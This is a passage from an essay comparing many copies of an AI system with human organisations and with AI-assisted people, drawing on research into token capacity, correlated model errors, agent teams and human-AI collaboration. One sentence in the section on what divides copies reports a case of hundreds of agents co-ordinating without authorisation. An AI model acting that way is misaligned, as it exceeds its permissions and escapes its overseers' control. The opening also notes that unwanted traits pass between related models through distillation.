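which can never be negative. Whatever the subject of the examples, imitating the teacher moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst leaves it no closer. The proof covers a small step, so it does not show how large the effect will be in a full training run.

The shared origin that lets developers average and merge models therefore also lets unwanted traits pass between them. A developer who distils from an unrelated model largely avoids this kind of transfer, but cannot average the two models. Faults visible in the training examples can still pass between unrelated models. If a teacher model's worked solutions all misread the same clause of planning law, a student model will learn to misread it too, whatever its origin.

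## Many copies compared with organisations and AI-assisted people

A company that can run one AI manager can run thousands, provided it has the hardware. According to premise 6, this multiplies whatever a single instance can do. The advantage this gives depends on how many copies can run, how well they work together, how often they make the same mistake and whom they compete with. Organisations already combine the work of thousands of people, who can use AI too.

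### How many copies could run

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's computers could match on tasks that AI can already do. They compared the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day with the number a single worker gets through.

They estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways, from its chips and from its use. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day if GPT-5 was about as large as they thought. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter as much for other customers brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

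It is harder to say how many tokens make up a day's work. Epoch AI tried two conversions:

| Assumption | Tokens per eight-hour day | Workers matched |
|---|---|---|
| People think at 380 words a minute, and a model's token is worth as much as a person's | 240,000 | 80 million |
| A software task that takes a person an hour takes GPT-5 between 100,000 and 1 million tokens | 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

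The final estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is only a rough guide, because the interval is so wide and the summary of the estimate gives the figure as "tens of millions". Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common guess at the brain's computing power gives about 100,000 workers instead.

Sumner's rewrite of Bun provides a check on the second conversion. It used 690 million output tokens for work he estimated at 6,000 engineering hours, or 115,000 tokens an hour. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would match the output of about 21 million engineers, but only on work that suits agents as well as the Bun rewrite did.

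The estimate measures the amount of work done, rather than the number of copies running. At 50 tokens a second, producing 19 trillion tokens a day takes about 4.4 million instances running around the clock. Most of that capacity is already in use, because the calculation counts messages that ChatGPT was sending to its users. OpenAI would have to turn customers away to use these instances for other work.

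Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the world's workforce is several hundred times larger. The number matters more in a small field. Epoch AI puts the staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, so even the low end of the range would be 40 times that number.

The October estimate is now a year old. It was based on OpenAI having computing power equal to 1.1 million H100 chips. Epoch AI has since put that figure at about 1.7 million, based on the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres. If nothing else had changed, the median would rise to about 11 million. But newer models need different numbers of tokens for the same work, and OpenAI may now use a different share of its chips to run models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and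 running models, which would allow a better update.

### Copies with a single goal

People in large groups have an incentive to leave the effort to others. Sotala takes this point from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that one person's contribution to a common goal makes almost no difference to what that person gets back.

Suppose an employee values an hour of free time at $20, working that hour would earn the company $100, and the company shares half of its extra earnings equally among the staff. With two employees, each gets $25, so the extra hour is worth working. With 1,000 employees, each gets only five cents. To motivate employees, companies use supervisors, contracts and individual bonuses, which cost money and can fail.

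A copy that cared only about the company's earnings would make the effort no matter how many colleagues it had. Sotala argues that developers might build minds without self-interest, especially if many copies exist and losing one does not threaten the purpose they share. Such copies would need no supervision to stop them from cheating one another. He also expects them to misunderstand one another less, because they would all use the same words for the same concepts. Bostrom makes a similar argument about a "copy clan", his term for a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal.

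Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which copies of one AI chief executive fill all the middle-management posts. Google has about 30,000 middle managers, and its chief executive sees only a filtered version of what they know. In Patel's firm, the copies review code, negotiate with suppliers and answer customers according to the same strategy. A central model directs them and absorbs what they learn. Since its decisions affect everything else, Patel thinks a company like Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing power for it, to simulate years of market developments before each major choice. The limits on long-range prediction apply to those simulations too, and much of the money might therefore buy little.

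The firm could also copy teams. If a group of agents did a good job of opening one factory, the furniture maker could start copies of the group in twenty countries, with its working relationships intact. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why outstanding companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied.

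### What could divide the copies

Identical minds can still want different things. Two copies of a selfish person each want their own comfort, so they will compete if there is only one bed. Sotala's argument depends on the copies having a goal that doesn't refer to themselves, such as "the company should prosper". He acknowledges that uploads might co-operate no better than people do now.

Today's agents get most of their goals from instructions, which differ by role. If the furniture maker tells one copy to cut the cost of timber and another to cut waste, the first will buy cheap, knotty boards that the second has to throw away. If both are told to raise profits, their goals no longer conflict, but they may still disagree about how to do it because they have seen different facts. Sumner's agents undid one another's work although they had the same weights and overall task.

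This does not rule out large-scale co-operation. METR documented a case from July 2026 in which hundreds of agents co-ordinated without authorisation.

Another, older objection to running a firm from the centre comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners do badly because much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, and the people who have it cannot pass all of it on. Putting a copy of the model in every post partly answers this, since each copy can act on what it sees. But if 30,000 managers each send the central model a daily report of 1,000 tokens, it receives 30 million tokens a day, 30 times the capacity of a one-million-token context window. Until models can learn continually, the central model would have to rely on summaries, as human chief executives do.

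Hayek also thought that prices reveal things nobody knew beforehand. A company learns what its sawmill is worth to others when they bid for it, but a firm that owned every sawmill would get no bids.

Patel accepts a related limit, also from Branwen. Planning inside a firm needs an outside test of success, which profits and losses provide in a market economy. Without one, the copies could keep improving by their own measures while customers wanted something else. Patel expects markets to keep providing this test, although he thinks much larger firms may become possible. He also expects the conflict of interest between managers and shareholders to get worse, because the copies in management would know nearly everything about the firm while shareholders would know no more than they do today.

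### A thousand copies with the same blind spot

Suppose the furniture maker asks 1,000 copies how long the factory permit will take and averages their answers. A single copy is typically wrong by four months. If the errors are independent, the average will typically be wrong by about four days. If any two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be wrong by about 2.8 months.

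Each copy's error then has two equally large sources. One is specific to that copy, and averaging removes it. The other is common to all the copies, such as a gap in their training data, and averaging leaves it untouched. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the derivation. With N copies, variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² · (1 + (N − 1)·ρ) / N

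With independent copies it would be σ² / N. The number of independent copies that would give an equally good average is therefore

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

which can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Errors are highly correlated, even between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. People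 would also exceed 33%, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with similar error rates. Human annotators also shared blind spots, but fewer than the models did. On this task and two similar ones, the annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, and the models between 2.2 and 2.5.

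Kohli treated any departure from the majority view of 100 people as an error, so a defensible reading that the models shared but most people rejected would count as a shared error.

Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, going from ten to twenty would raise that number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

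In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had teams of up to 30 instances estimate quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. Errors common to all instances of a model made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging their estimates reduced the typical error by only about 6%. The models were small, and most had to answer before reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to leading systems.

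Copies are much more useful when there is a way to identify the right answer. In the same experiment, a single instance came within one order of magnitude of the correct answer on 31.6% of the questions, and the average of 30 instances did so on 33.4%. But at least one of the 30 did so on 57.3%. If a computer can check a proof or a test can check a program, one success in a thousand attempts is enough.

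Majority votes can also gain more than the table suggests. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers agents that all copy a single answer with some probability and otherwise answer independently. Suppose a thousand such agents copy half the time, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right 60% of the time when they copy and almost always when they answer independently, or about 80% of the time overall. Two independent voters who settled ties by tossing a coin would be right only 60% of the time. The equivalence between a thousand copies and two independent ones therefore holds for averages but not for every way of combining judgements.

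Shared errors are most serious for a firm like Patel's. If one manager in ten would misread a new clause of planning law, a company with 100 independent managers can expect about ten mistakes, and the other 90 managers may notice them. If 100 copies all read the clause the same way, the expected number of mistakes is the same, but there is a 10% chance that all of them get it wrong, with no dissenting colleague to notice.

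Weighting the votes differently hardly helps. Standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that a mix of five small models did better than any one of them at order-of-magnitude estimates, but mixed teams did no better than their strongest member at questions with a single right answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the reasoning behind the answers instead of counting them.

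### Teams of agents at work

Most organisations divide work as well as combine opinions. Researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the most extensive test of whether AI agents gain from dividing work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

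The teams took four forms. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In centralised teams, one agent assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, the agents discussed the task among themselves, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and direct discussion. The single agent had the same total computing budget as each team.

| Task | Single agent's average score | Best team, compared with single agent | Worst team, compared with single agent |
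|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| System administration and similar work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

The financial tasks divide well. One agent can read the regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines the findings. In the Minecraft tasks, the player has to craft an object, and each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one step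 to find and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents' messages to each other used up budget they needed for reasoning.

Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already did well, and they tended to stop helping once its success rate passed about 45%. This pattern is loose, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results. The software and system administration tests used just 20 tasks each, so a 2% difference on them is not meaningful.

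The equal budgets make this a fair test of organisation, but premise 6 concerns adding copies, each with its own computing power. A furniture maker that could afford ten agents would not give each a tenth of the usual budget. A larger budget would probably reduce the losses in Minecraft but would not create a gain, because the extra agents would still have nothing useful to do.

Larger teams face a problem that Fred Brooks described in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Among 1,000 workers there are 499,500 pairs who might need to talk. A hierarchy in which each supervisor has ten subordinates needs only 1,110 connections for the same workers, but information then passes through several summaries on the way up. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have blamed the limits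 of larger teams of AI agents on redundant output, lack of diversity and the growing effort of coordination.

Human organisations have these problems too, and copies are better placed to solve some of them. An agent can read a colleague's entire record in minutes, and a manager can disband a team without anyone objecting. When work divides well and is easy to check, as happened with Bun, dozens of copies can already do in days what would take a human team months, but adding copies doesn't speed up tasks whose steps depend on one another.

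### An AI chief executive and a human with AI advisers

Comparing AI with unaided people ignores what people can do with AI's help. Barak and Edelman therefore imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI systems. They expect the AI firm to have little advantage, if any.

In the human-led firm, the AI simulates the effects of decisions and may recommend one, but it has to explain how that decision improves something people understand. For example, it might suggest selling chairs at a loss to gain market share. The AI chief executive can follow strategies that have no short explanation, so the board would have to trust it for years before seeing a result. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would trust it that long, and they think such strategies rarely succeed in an unpredictable world.

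If they are right about the strategies, having to explain a plan puts the human-led firm at very little disadvantage. They add that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover.

This last argument works better for engineering than for strategy. Barak and Edelman themselves define long-term goals as ones where nobody can confidently judge a plan until someone carries it out. A human chief executive can follow the adviser's reasoning about market share without being able to tell whether it is right. Requiring the executive's approval then adds little protection against a bad plan and may block a good one.

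How much the human contributes depends on how well they choose when to overrule the machine. Suppose each decision has two options and the AI picks the right one with probability a. The human overrules a share h of its wrong choices and a share f of its right ones. Together they are right with probability

a·(1 − f) + (1 − a)·h

which is higher than a only if h / f is greater than a / (1 − a). When the AI is right half the time, the human only has to overrule wrong choices more readily than right ones. When it is right 80% of the time, the human has to be more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong choice, and at 99%, more than 99 times. A person whose judgement stays the same can therefore go from helping to doing harm as the AI improves.

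### When a person adds something

Chess seems to have gone through this change. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and began promoting contests between human-computer teams the following year. In 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s such teams consistently beat computers playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would no longer contribute anything.

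People thus remained useful in chess for years after machines overtook the best individual player. In business, a manager can know things that nobody has told the machine, such as that the head of the permit office is about to retire. People may therefore remain useful for longer there, though the manager could also share this knowledge with the machine.

The broadest evidence outside chess is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

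Most of these systems were much weaker than today's, and many of the experiments involved simple classification. About a tenth of the results came from tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, and the combinations seemed to do better at these tasks than at making decisions.

If AI systems become better than people at strategy, the pattern suggests that a human chief executive would make the firm's decisions worse. The human-led firm wins only if AI has no such advantage. Barak and Edelman's thought experiment therefore depends on their claim about long-range prediction and adds little independent support for it.

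Two medical studies show doctors making poor use of good AI advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors working without it. In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own impressions, although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that it would be better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have them decide together.

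People assisted by AI can do better when the AI sorts their cases. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI system sorted breast scans by risk. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read the most suspicious ones. In 2025 Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported that radiologists using this system found 29% more cancers than with the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it didn't measure how much the radiologists added.

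People still add a great deal on long tasks, as they did when OpenAI's agents got stuck on research work. An engineer who can rescue a stalled project is useful even if the agent is better at most of the individual steps.

Speed puts a different pressure on the human-led firm. If its agents make 10,000 decisions a day and the chief executive has time to examine 20, the other 9,980 go through unexamined or wait. A competitor run by AI doesn't have to wait for human review, so the human-led firm will probably delegate more and more. Barak and Edelman's picture still largely holds if the 20 decisions the chief executive examines are the ones that set the firm's direction, but the chief executive may depend on the agents to pick them.
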